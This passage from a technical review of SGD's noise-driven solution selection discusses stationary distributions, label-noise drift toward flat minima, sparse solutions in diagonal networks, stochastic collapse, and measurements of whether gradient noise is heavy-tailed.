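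Smith and Le reply that the Bayesian evidence does not change under such rescaling. It depends on each curvature relative to the strength of the penalty on large parameters, and the penalty must be rescaled along with the parameters to keep the model the same. *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru, 2021) gives a more direct reply. If v is the shift from a minimum of the training loss to the nearby minimum of the test loss, and H is the Hessian of the test loss, then the test loss is higher at the training minimum than at its own minimum by about ½vᵀHv. Rescaling that makes a direction four times as curved also halves the shift in that direction, so this difference stays the same.

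These replies defend a link between flatness and generalisation. Whether SGD selects flat minima is a separate question, because SGD depends on the coordinates. Rescaling a parameter changes its gradient and how far each step moves it, so flatness in the training coordinates can affect where SGD ends up. But a bias toward flat points affects the network's behaviour only if the network computes different functions at flat and sharp points.

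### Stationary distributions with currents

The Gibbs distribution describes an equilibrium in a strict sense. Jastrzębski and colleagues explain that movement between any two regions is equally frequent in both directions, so there is no net flow of probability. A distribution can also be stationary without this balance, just as the water level in a stirred cup stays constant while the water circulates.

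Such circulation arises even in a quadratic bowl with constant Gaussian noise. The parameters tend to circle the minimum in one direction unless the noise covariance and the Hessian have the same eigenvectors.

Even without currents, points with equal loss can have different long-run densities. In a quadratic bowl, the formula of Mandt and colleagues gives a variance of ησ²/(2λ) along a direction with curvature λ. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature (σ² = cλ), the parameter variance is ηc/2 in every direction. The density then has round contours even though the contours of the loss are ellipses. Ignashin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language-model experiment, where the measured spread was about the same in each of the 20 sharpest directions.

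Chaudhari and Soatto (2018) showed that the stationary density of SGD in general has the form exp(−Φ/T₀), where T₀ is proportional to the learning rate and the potential Φ depends on both the loss and the noise covariance. They also found that SGD can settle into cycles instead of stopping at a point. The formula could predict where SGD spends its time if Φ were known, but explicit expressions for Φ exist only in special cases such as linear regression. Bradley and colleagues derived a more explicit approximation, in which SGD again favours low curvature, though of this effective potential rather than of the training loss.

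### Training stops before equilibrium

Reaching equilibrium between basins can take far longer than any training run. If the barrier is 20 times the temperature and both curvatures in Kramers' formula are 1, a single escape takes about 3 billion units of time, or 30 billion steps at η = 0.1. Mandt and colleagues use long escape times to justify studying one basin on its own. Long escape times also imply that the odds of a finished network being in one basin rather than another may be far from their long-run values.

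Existing experiments also fit poorly with equilibrium between basins. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained small networks on images of clothing and found that a larger η/B led to less curved endpoints. The Gibbs distribution predicts that η/B has no effect on the choice between equally deep minima. If the noise is proportional to curvature, equilibrium predicts the opposite of what they found, because more noise makes both basins easier to leave and weakens the preference for the flat one.

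Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain the discrepancy by when training settles into one basin. They trained a network on handwritten digits with SGD, saved it at many points, and continued from each point with full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and so descended into whichever basin SGD occupied at that point. To tell whether two continuations had reached the same solution, they compared which test images each one misclassified. Continuations from early points reached different solutions, but those from after a certain "freezing time" all reached similar ones. The freezing time usually came no later than the point at which the network classified every training image correctly.

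Until training froze, continuations started later reached flatter solutions with lower test loss. Across learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, a larger ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) delayed freezing and led to flatter endpoints. Yang and colleagues reproduced this in a model where, as training proceeds, two valleys grow flatter and the barrier between them grows higher. The model's equilibrium odds shift towards the flatter valley over time. Stronger noise weakens the preference for that valley at any given moment, but it also keeps the process moving until the odds are more lopsided. The delay has the larger effect, so stronger noise makes the process more likely to end in the flatter valley.

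This is better evidence for selection by noise than the equilibrium argument is, because it includes when selection stops. But it comes mostly from one small task, where test accuracy barely varied. Some of the flattening during the continuations also reflects rescaling between layers, which doesn't change the function the network computes, though Yang and colleagues argue that this affects all the continuations similarly.

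Escape formulas can also be useful before training reaches equilibrium. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies Kramers' law to grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after the training error has levelled off. In one experiment with 25 training examples, a network stayed in a simpler solution for about 1,500 epochs, and its test error fell sharply after it left. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) use a known Gibbs limit to bound the average training loss at every time, including before equilibrium. Their result applies to training with deliberately added Langevin noise and doesn't identify which minimum the process reaches.

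### Flat directions with nothing to settle into

On some losses, the Langevin model has no stationary distribution. For the two-parameter network, the Gibbs density is proportional to exp(−(w₁w₂ − 1)²/T). Integrating over w₂ at a fixed w₁ gives √(πT)/|w₁|, so the stretch of valley from w₁ = 1 to 10 has as much mass as the stretch from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. The total mass is therefore infinite, and the density cannot be normalized. SGD on the same loss drifts to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A small penalty on large weights would make the total mass finite.

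Ignashin and colleagues found similar spreading in their analysis of SGD near a minimum. The variance levels off along steep directions but grows in proportion to the number of steps along nearly flat ones. They conclude that SGD has no stationary distribution along these directions. They measured the same pattern in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly.

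Growth over a limited run doesn't prove that the variance would grow forever. By their formula, the variance in a direction with curvature 0.001 takes roughly 50,000 steps to level off at η = 0.01. Their test on the larger language model covered only the 20 sharpest directions. But very slow levelling has much the same effect on selection as none, because the final position along the valley still depends on the starting point and the length of the run.

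Noise that disappears can also prevent a Gibbs distribution from forming. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares SGD with simulated Langevin noise in networks that compute linear functions. Without label noise, the measured quantity ended at a single value under SGD, as it would under gradient descent, while Gaussian noise kept it spread out. With label noise, SGD's distribution looked roughly like a Gibbs distribution at the end of training, though the researchers suspect that it would eventually collapse to a point too.

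### Where thermodynamics works

Equilibrium descriptions work better when the parameters can move only within a limited space. In a scale-invariant network, normalisation layers cancel any change in the overall size of the weights, so only the direction of the weight vector affects the output. The possible directions form a sphere, which has finite area.

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, studied such networks with weight decay. The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so noisy steps lengthen the vector, and weight decay shortens it. With d weights and weight decay ω, the two effects balance at the length

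r = (ησ²(d − 1)/(2ω))^(1/4),

where σ² is the average noise variance per direction at length 1. If weight decay plays the part of pressure and r²/2 that of volume, this becomes the ideal gas law: pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. When the noise is equally strong in all directions, the directions follow a Gibbs distribution, and simulations in three dimensions matched it closely.

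Sadrtdinov and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training a thin version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The network had 43,692 weights, few enough to avoid overparameterisation, and each run lasted a million steps. They varied the learning rate and weight decay. Because σ² changed with these settings, they used its measured value in the formula. The predicted length of the vector matched the measured length well except when the learning rate and weight decay were both large. In those runs, the finite step size, which the SDE neglects, made the vector longer than predicted.

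They also measured the entropy S, which describes how widely the weights spread, and tested the relation

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log ω) = (d − 1)/2.

After they smoothed the noisy entropy estimates, the two sides of the relation agreed to within about 3%. This is a weaker test of the thermodynamic model than it looks, because the relation follows from scale invariance alone. If you multiply the weights by a, the learning rate by a² and the weight decay by 1/a², SGD follows the same path at a times the size. The weights' directions don't change, and the entropy rises by (d − 1) log a, as the relation requires. The relation would therefore hold for any stationary distribution of these directions, even one that isn't a Gibbs distribution.

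Predicting the length is a more informative success, since the prediction depends on the balance between noise and weight decay. But the length does not affect what a scale-invariant network computes. The entropy estimates use 1,000 weight vectors taken 25 steps apart in a single run. They can show how widely SGD spreads within the region that run has reached, but measuring the odds of SGD ending up in one region rather than another would take many independent runs.

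## Small models in which the equation names the selected solution

Equilibrium accounts describe a process that has had time to visit every basin. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) studied a more limited kind of selection, namely where SGD goes along a minimiser manifold after reaching it. They gave SGD more time as the learning rate η shrank, a case that the fixed-time approximation theorems don't cover.

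In this limit, training has two phases. SGD first follows gradient flow for about 1/η steps until it reaches the manifold, then takes about 1/η² steps to move a noticeable distance along it. At η = 0.001, the phases last roughly a thousand and a million steps, up to constants that depend on the loss and the noise. Jumps between basins take far longer, so they can be ignored.

### The equation for the slow phase

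The derivation tracks Φ(x), the point where gradient flow from x would land on the manifold. Moving downhill from x doesn't change the landing point, so the fast descent drops out and only the effects of noise remain. Using a theorem that Katzenberger proved in 1991, Li, Wang and Arora showed that SGD's position on the manifold converges in distribution to the solution Y of

dY = PΣ^(1/2) dW + ½∇²Φ[Σ] dt,

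where one unit of time is 1/η² steps. The matrix P keeps only the part of a movement that runs along the manifold, and ∇²Φ[Σ] adds up the second derivatives of Φ, weighted by the entries of the noise covariance.

They then expressed Φ through the loss. Split Σ into a part Σ_T along the manifold, a part Σ_N across it and a mixed part Σ_NT. Let H be the Hessian, H⁺ its inverse in the curved directions, and ∇³L[M] the gradient of tr(HM) with M held fixed. The equation becomes

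dY = Σ_T^(1/2) dW − ½H⁺∇³L[Σ_T] dt − P∇³L[H⁺Σ_NT] dt − ½P∇³L[S] dt,

where S solves HS + SH = Σ_N. Multiplied by η, S is the covariance of SGD's fluctuations across the valley.

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Σ_T^(1/2) dW | random motion along the manifold |
| −½H⁺∇³L[Σ_T] dt | bends that motion so that it follows the manifold |
| −P∇³L[H⁺Σ_NT] dt | drift from the correlation between noise along and across the manifold |
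| −½P∇³L[S] dt | drift towards places where fluctuations across the valley raise the loss less |

If the noise acts only across the valley, only the last term remains, so the motion is deterministic and the landing point determines where training ends. With Langevin noise, the random motion remains. The last term then lowers the product of the nonzero curvatures, but on the hyperbola this drift is too weak to hold the parameters near (1, 1). This agrees with the Gibbs density for that loss having infinite mass.

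### Why label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian

Label noise SGD adds δ or −δ to the correct answer, with a fresh random sign at every step. Take a loss of half the squared error and a batch size of 1. At a perfect fit, each example's gradient is then ±δ times the gradient of the network's output. The Hessian there is the average of the products of these same output gradients, so Σ = δ²H. The equation for S gives δ²/2 in every curved direction, and the whole equation reduces to

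dY = −(δ²/4) P∇tr(H) dt.

SGD therefore moves along the manifold in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its curvatures. The fluctuations have variance ηδ²/2 in every curved direction and raise the average loss by (ηδ²/4) tr(H). The loss itself is flat along the manifold, so the only slope there comes from this small added term. Blanc and colleagues had found the drift in 2020, but their analysis covered only η^(−1.6) steps, during which the parameters move a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes as η shrinks.

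The two-parameter network shows the whole process. Fix the input and the correct answer at 1, so that L = ½(uv − 1)². Gradient flow obeys

du/dt = −(uv − 1)v and dv/dt = −(uv − 1)u,

so u² − v² never changes. A start with u² − v² = 3.75 and both parameters positive leads to (2, ½), and training stops there. On the curve uv = 1, the trace of the Hessian is u² + v², which is lowest where |u| = |v|.

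With label noise, let r be the error uv − 1 ∓ δ. Each step subtracts ηrv from u and ηru from v, which multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r². Without noise, r soon reaches zero and u² − v² hardly changes. Label noise keeps r² near δ², so after k steps on the curve u² − v² has shrunk by a factor of about exp(−η²δ²k), as the limiting equation predicts. With η = 0.01 and δ = 1, SGD takes about a hundred steps to cut its initial distance from the curve near (2, ½) by 99%, and about 46,000 steps to cut u² − v² by the same percentage.

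The fluctuations raise the average of r² above δ², to 2δ²/(2 − ηs), where s = u² + v². Finite steps therefore speed up the drift at sharp points, and double it at ηs = 1. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves a general version of this correction. For an eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the penalty is −log(1 − ηλ/2)/(2η), which is close to λ/4 when ηλ is small but grows faster for large eigenvalues. The theorem allows learning rates almost up to the stability limit of gradient descent, but it requires ηδ²/B to be small and guarantees only that SGD comes close to a stationary point of the penalised loss at some step.

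Damian and colleagues also started training networks from solutions with perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy. Label noise SGD moved the networks to flatter solutions that generalised well.

### Sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks

Where SGD ends on the hyperbola makes no difference to behaviour, but in a diagonal linear network the choice of solution matters. The network predicts β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, where each coefficient is βⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and SGD trains the a's and b's. With fewer examples than inputs, many different β fit the data, and they give different predictions on new inputs. (The two-parameter network is the case of a single input, with a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2.)

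Each step of SGD on one example multiplies aⱼ by 1 − ε and bⱼ by 1 + ε, where ε is proportional to η, the error and xⱼ. Their product is therefore multiplied by 1 − ε², so it shrinks whatever the sign of the error. The data constrain only the differences βⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ². As the product shrinks towards zero, so does the smaller of aⱼ and bⱼ, and aⱼ² + bⱼ² falls towards |βⱼ|.

With inputs of ±1, the trace of the Hessian is 4 times the sum of all aⱼ² + bⱼ². Minimising it is therefore the same as minimising |β₁| + … + |β_d|, the ℓ₁ norm of β. Statisticians have long minimised this norm to find solutions with few nonzero coefficients. Li, Wang and Arora used this to prove that, if the true β has k nonzero coefficients, label noise SGD recovers it from on the order of k ln d examples, which is the best order any method can achieve. The result holds for almost every starting point if η is small enough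 and training lasts on the order of 1/η² steps.

Gradient descent without noise can do much worse. If the initial weights are very large, they barely change as the network fits the data, so the network behaves like its linear approximation at the start. Theorists call this the kernel regime. Gradient descent then finds a dense β close to its starting value, and its expected error is at least 1 − n/d times the error from always predicting zero. With n = 1,000 examples and d = 10,000 inputs, its expected error is at least 90% of the error from predicting zero. Gradient descent therefore needs on the order of d examples to learn the function.

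HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, had already proved recovery from large initial weights in a simpler model with βⱼ = vⱼ². Their proof requires on the order of k² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and a learning rate that falls in three stages. With k = 100 nonzero coefficients among d = 10,000, k² is 10,000, while k ln d is about 920 (before constants).

HaoChen and colleagues were mainly concerned with the shape of the noise. Label noise changes each weight in proportion to its size, so it shrinks any weight that the data don't hold in place. Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere doesn't have this effect. They proved that when the true β is zero and n ≤ d/3, the Gibbs density has infinite mass at every temperature, with high probability. In simulations with 100 parameters, Gaussian noise eventually made the parameters diverge, while label noise and minibatch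 noise led to good solutions. They saw a similar contrast when training VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Label noise improved large-batch training by about 15%, enough to match small batches, while tuned Gaussian noise improved it by about 2%.

### Minibatch noise and the loss integral

Ordinary training usually has no added label noise. Its minibatch noise fades as the fit improves, so it can only influence selection along the way. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021), worked out this influence exactly for an SDE whose noise is proportional to the weights and to the square root of the loss. All weights start at a value α. With high probability, the process converges to a perfect fit, and this is the solution that gradient flow would favour if its weights had started at

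αⱼ* = α exp(−2ηmⱼ∫L dt),

where mⱼ is the mean square of input j and the integral runs over the whole of training.

Gradient flow from a small α favours solutions with a small ℓ₁ norm, while a large α leads to the kernel regime. Noise lowers the effective α and so makes the solution sparser. For example, if ηmⱼ∫L dt = 1, the effective α is 14% of the actual one. The formula combines the factors 1 − ε² over the run, since the squared errors add up to the loss integral. A slower fall in the loss makes the integral larger and the solution sparser. Steady label noise would make the corresponding integral infinite, so it can remove the influence of the starting point entirely.

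Pesme and colleagues tested the theory on problems with 40 examples, 100 inputs and 5 nonzero coefficients. At the same learning rate, simulations of the SDE closely tracked SGD's training and test losses. They also computed the effective starting weights from one SGD run and started gradient descent there. This gradient descent run reached the same test loss as SGD, well below that of gradient descent from the original weights.

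This is unusually strong evidence for an SDE, because β determines the network's output on every possible input. But the effective α depends on the whole loss curve, so it is known only after the run. The proven effect is also modest. For the learning rates the theorem covers, ηmⱼ∫L dt stays below a fixed constant, so the noise lowers α by at most a constant factor. Proving a larger reduction, by a power of α, requires a stronger assumption. For very large α, Pesme and colleagues expect the loss integral to vanish and SGD to end where gradient flow does. Minibatch noise alone would then not move SGD out of the kernel regime, whereas label noise does.

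The result also depends on the directions of the noise. In linear regression, SGD moves only within the span of the training inputs. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore require the noise in an SDE model to have the right covariance and to span the same directions as SGD's noise. Pesme and colleagues point out that their description of the selected solution would fail if the noise were equal in all directions.

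Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended the analysis to diagonal networks of any depth, working directly with the discrete steps of gradient descent and SGD instead of an SDE. Training again converges to the solution that gradient flow would select from slightly different initial weights, and this solution is related to a weighted ℓ₁ norm. For gradient descent, they bound this shift in the initial weights by the largest step size times a constant that contains the fourth power of the depth. Earlier work had derived the discrete result from gradient flow, which required exponentially small steps. In the two-layer case with positive coefficients, finite steps lower the effective starting weights even without noise, so sparsity in these models doesn't prove that noise had an effect.

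A sparse solution generalises well here because the true β is sparse. If two features fit the training data equally well, the solution with the smaller norm might not use the intended feature.

### Stochastic collapse

Strong noise can also pull training away from every minimum. Near (0, 0) in the two-parameter network, the error is about −1 ∓ δ, and a step multiplies u + v by 1 + η ± ηδ. The slope of the loss makes u + v grow by a fraction η per step, but the fluctuations of size ηδ shrink it by an average of about η²δ²/2 per step, just as a 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves 99% of the original. If ηδ² exceeds 2, the shrinkage is stronger than the growth, and parameters that come close enough to (0, 0) tend to converge to it. At η = 0.01, this requires label noise with δ above about 14. The network then outputs zero for every input, even though the loss at (0, 0) is ½ and a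 perfect fit exists.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, studied this effect in general by looking for invariant sets, regions of parameter space that SGD can't leave once it is inside. In one kind, all the weights into and out of some neuron are zero. This requires an activation function that is zero at zero, as most are. In another kind, two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In both cases the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

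In one dimension, suppose the invariant set is θ = 0 and the noise variance near it is κθ². The SDE is then attracted to zero if

L″(0) + ηκ/2 > 0,

and not if the sum is negative. Since L″(0) may be negative, even a maximum of the loss can attract training. In more dimensions, Chen and colleagues proved a condition that is sufficient but not necessary.

They used a two-layer linear network to explain how collapse could help generalisation. The network learns from noisy examples, and under their assumptions the relation it has to learn splits into independent components, each with its own strength. If the learning rate is η and the gradient noise has amplitude ζ, the network never learns components weaker than ηζ²/2, which are the ones most likely to reflect noise in the data. A tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers this threshold tenfold, so some of the suppressed components start to grow.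 But the longer the network trained at the higher rate, the closer these components are to zero and the longer they take to recover. This would explain why a long period at a high learning rate can improve the final result even after the loss has levelled off.

Chen and colleagues then looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced the usual ReLU activation function with a smooth one because ReLU has extra symmetries that could enlarge the invariant sets. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Larger learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. In another experiment, the researchers cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at various points after step 10,000, by which time training loss and test accuracy had levelled off. The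 later they cut it, the fewer distinct neurons remained and the higher the final test accuracy was.

Redundant neurons on this scale are good evidence that something like collapse happens in real networks, but the evidence for the SDE's account of it is weaker. In that account κ is inversely proportional to B, so smaller batches should act like larger learning rates. But Chen and colleagues found that batch size affected the number of distinct neurons in complex ways. The experiment with later cuts fits the theory, but it doesn't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training at a high learning rate.

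### Obstacles to applying the results to ordinary training

The slow phase can be very long. In the two-parameter network with independent label noise on each of B examples, u² − v² falls by a factor of e in about B/(η²δ²) steps, which is 128 million steps for η = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and B = 128. A larger learning rate would shorten this phase, but the theorem of Li, Wang and Arora describes the limit of small η and gives no estimate of the error at any particular value.

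The theorem also requires a smooth manifold on which the Hessian has the same number of positive eigenvalues everywhere. In diagonal networks, the sparse solution lies on the boundary of the manifold, where the limiting equation is undefined, so Li, Wang and Arora needed a separate argument to show that the flow converges to it.

Networks with normalisation layers and weight decay have no such manifold. Shrinking the weights leaves their output unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the penalised loss has no minimum. *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2022) recovers a limiting equation by rescaling both time and the length of the weight vector. For learning rate η and weight decay ω, the slow phase takes about 1/(ηω) steps, up to logarithmic factors. At η = 0.8 and ω = 0.0005, 1/(ηω) is only 2,500 steps. With these settings on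 CIFAR-10, training and test accuracy levelled off within 100 epochs, but waiting longer before cutting the learning rate still gave higher final test accuracy. This supports the idea that training makes hidden progress after the accuracy curves flatten, though it doesn't test the equation's prediction of where the network goes. The paper's proof of convergence to a single equilibrium also assumes noise in every direction along the manifold.

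For ordinary minibatch training with squared error, the main obstacle is that the noise disappears at a perfect fit. Every term in the limiting equation contains Σ, which is zero there, so Y stays at its landing point. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that approaches zero only as the network's outputs grow without bound. Their noise never vanishes completely, but they have no manifold of zero-loss solutions to drift along. Pesme and colleagues' formula describes selection by fading noise, but only in diagonal linear networks.

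## Measurements of gradient noise: Gaussian or heavy-tailed

The SDE model keeps only the mean and covariance of the gradient noise. This matters most for predicting how training escapes a basin, because a process with Gaussian noise has to climb out gradually. If minibatch noise were occasionally extremely large, training could leave a basin in one step.

### The central limit theorem and stable distributions

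The central limit argument for Gaussian noise assumes that the gradients of individual examples have finite variance.

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The debate about SGD concerns power laws, for which

P(|X| > t) ∝ t^(−α)

at large t. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means heavier tails. At α = 1.5, deviations beyond 10 units are only about 32 times rarer than deviations beyond 1 unit. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, they are about 10²² times rarer.

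If α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the usual central limit theorem does not apply. A generalised version gives an α-stable distribution as the limit. Symmetric α-stable distributions satisfy E exp(iωX) = exp(−|σω|^α), where σ sets the width. α = 2 gives the Gaussian, and smaller values give power-law tails.

The sum of n independent α-stable numbers has the same distribution as a single one, stretched by a factor of n^(1/α). Averaging over a batch of B examples therefore narrows the noise by a factor of B^(1 − 1/α). For B = 64, the factor is 8 for Gaussian noise (α = 2) but only 2 at α = 1.2, and at α = 1 averaging doesn't reduce the noise.

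Gradient noise can't have infinite variance with a finite dataset, because at fixed parameters there are only finitely many possible minibatch gradients. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* defends the Gaussian approximation by arguing that the noise is finite in practice. But a heavy-tailed stable distribution could still better describe the noise over the range of magnitudes that occurs in training, so measurements are needed to tell which fits better.

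### The first tail-index measurements

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, studied fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. They also studied the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every 100 steps, they computed the noise in each minibatch gradient and combined the entries of all these noise vectors into one list.

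Their estimator relies on the stretching rule. It divides the list of numbers X into groups of K₁, adds up each group to get a sum Y, and compares typical sizes:

1/α = (average of log|Y| − average of log|X|) / log K₁.

The sum of 100 independent, mean-zero Gaussian numbers is typically 10 times as large as one of them. If the numbers instead come from an α-stable distribution with α = 1, the sum is typically 100 times as large.

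The estimates were far from 2 in every configuration. They lay between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for AlexNet once it was wide enough to perform well. Changing the batch size had little effect, although the central limit theorem would predict a rise towards 2 with larger batches. The estimate fell quickly early in training, and when it reached its lowest value, accuracy suddenly dropped and then recovered. Şimşekli and colleagues interpreted this as a jump, but couldn't tell whether SGD had landed in another basin or in a different part of the same one.

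### Escape by jumps

They proposed replacing the Wiener process with an α-stable Lévy motion Z, whose changes over separate intervals are independent and α-stable:

dX = −∇L(X) dt + η^((α−1)/α) σ dZ.

For α < 2, the paths of Z contain jumps. In one dimension, with a small noise amplitude ε, the mean time to move a distance a from the minimum is approximately

(α/2) × (a/ε)^α.

The formula for escape time under heavy-tailed noise doesn't include the height of the barrier. With tail index α = 1.2 and noise amplitude ε, escape from a bowl whose edge is a distance a = 10ε from the minimum takes about 10 units of time. With Brownian noise of the same amplitude and a bowl of curvature 1, escape takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰ units.

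If two valleys have their minima at distances m₁ and m₂ from the barrier between them, the Lévy process spends (m₂/m₁)^α times as long in the second as in the first. When the valleys are equally deep, this is close to the Langevin model's prediction. A valley ten times as wide is favoured by a factor of about 16 at α = 1.2, and by a factor of 10 under the Langevin model. The predictions differ more when the sharper valley is deeper, because the Langevin model's Gibbs distribution can then favour it exponentially, while the Lévy ratio does not depend on depth. The Lévy process also moves between valleys much faster, so a training run could plausibly get close to the long-run ratio.

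The escape theorems assume positive curvature at each minimum. Minima in overparameterised networks can have flat directions, a case Şimşekli and colleagues list as an open problem. The theorems also assume constant noise amplitude, so jumps would continue even after the network fits the training data perfectly, whereas under squared error the minibatch noise vanishes at that point.

### Why pooled coordinates can mislead

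The estimator is accurate when its inputs are independent draws from one stable distribution. Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, objected that the noise in different parameters isn't independent, and that the 2019 measurements only assumed it follows a stable distribution. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* adds that using a single tail index for all parameters assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction.

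Differences in noise scale between parameters can alone produce the low estimates of α. Suppose the noise in every parameter is Gaussian and independent, with standard deviation 100 for one parameter in each group of 100 and 1 for the rest. Most entries then have size about 1, but the one large entry in each group makes the group's sum about 100 times as large. The estimator gives α = 1.01, although no parameter has heavy-tailed noise. Correlation has a similar effect. If the 100 entries in a group are Gaussian and always equal, their sum is 100 times as large as each entry, and the estimate is 1. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the method can classify Gaussian data as non-Gaussian.

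An extended version of the study, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2019), addressed some of these problems. It corrected a histogram that had mixed noise from all of training. In the corrected version, the noise sizes for AlexNet looked roughly Gaussian after the first step and heavy-tailed by the last. It also estimated α for each layer and tested stability directly by checking whether sums of two or three noise samples had the same estimated index as single samples. MNIST networks passed this test, but individual layers in some CIFAR-10 networks failed by a wide margin.

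The stability check doesn't remove the objection to pooling. In the example with one strong parameter per group, adding two samples multiplies every standard deviation by √2 and leaves the estimate at 1.01, so this Gaussian noise would also pass the check, provided the strong parameters line up. The extended study still assumes the same α for every coordinate and leaves the general case open. This matters because, according to the study's summary of the escape theory, if the noise has components with different tail indices, the smallest index determines the exit time when the noise is weak. A pooled estimate may not reveal that index.

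### Noise across minibatches

The SDE depends on the distribution of gradient noise across minibatches with the parameters held fixed. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* measured the length of the noise vector this way. For batches larger than 16, the histogram resembled that of Gaussian noise. Pooling the noise across parameters instead reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution.

Panigrahi and colleagues projected the noise from 1,000 minibatches onto 1,000 random directions and ran formal tests of Gaussianity on the projections in each direction. For ResNet-18, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and at no point with batches of 32. Other networks behaved similarly.

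These results count against α-stable noise with α below 2, even at the small batch size of B = 32, because averaging more examples would leave such noise α-stable rather than make it Gaussian. The results are weaker evidence that each parameter's noise is Gaussian, because a random projection sums contributions from many parameters, and that sum can look Gaussian even if the contributions are not.

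Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested individual parameters. They fixed the weights of LeNet, a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters, and recorded 5,000 minibatch gradients. At random initial weights, with CIFAR-10 images and batches of 100, they found:

| What varies | Consistent with a power law | Consistent with a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
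| The parameter, within one minibatch gradient | 81.8% of gradients | 0.3% of gradients |
| The minibatch, for one parameter | no parameters | 66.8% of parameters |

This reconciles most of the conflicting evidence. The power law describes how much gradient sizes differ across parameters, and Xie and colleagues trace it to the noise covariance Σ, whose eigenvalues also follow a power law. An SDE with the correct Σ already includes these differences.

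The noise isn't exactly Gaussian either. A test at the 5% level should accept about 95% of parameters whose noise is Gaussian, but the acceptance rate stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000. The noise in a substantial minority of parameters is therefore neither Gaussian nor power-law. Li, Malladi and Arora matched SGD's test accuracy using Gaussian noise with the same covariance, so this departure from Gaussian noise need not affect accuracy.

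The same study also casts doubt on the assumption, used in the exponential escape formulas, that noise variance is proportional to curvature. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* reported a correlation of up to 0.999 between matching entries of the noise covariance and the Hessian, but Xie and colleagues point out that this evidence covered only small eigenvalues. They found that the two matrices sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten among the largest eigenvalues. An error that large in the noise along an escape route would change the exponent in Kramers' formula by the same factor.

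### Language models

Text is a more plausible source of heavy tails than images are. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) connects heavy tails to Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare. If a parameter receives a large gradient only when a certain word appears, and one example in 10,000 contains that word, most batches of 100 contribute nothing to the parameter's gradient and a few contribute a lot. The noise has finite variance, but it is close to Gaussian only for batches much larger than 10,000.

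Yu and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on web text and estimated the tail index with Şimşekli and colleagues' method. They found that the size of the noise grew roughly in proportion to the size of the gradient. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, used the same estimator on a language model with 287 million parameters. The index was near 2 for the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different words. It was between 1.18 and 1.27 for the output matrices of the feed-forward layers, and between 1.12 and 1.25 for an image network.

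Zhang and Lin call these pooled estimates descriptive. Values near 2 are easier to interpret than low ones, because unequal noise strengths across parameters and positive correlations both lower the estimate. A value of 1.2 could reflect rare large noise values, unequal strengths or both. Distinguishing these causes would require following each parameter across minibatches, as in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

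Other measurements concern the strength of the noise rather than its shape. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) estimated the noise variance in OLMo2 language models of several sizes, using 32 batches of four sequences at each point. The variance grew with distance from the initial parameters, but more slowly than the square of that distance. An SDE with position-dependent Σ can reproduce this growth, but a Langevin model can't because its noise is constant.

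### Power-law parameters without heavy-tailed noise

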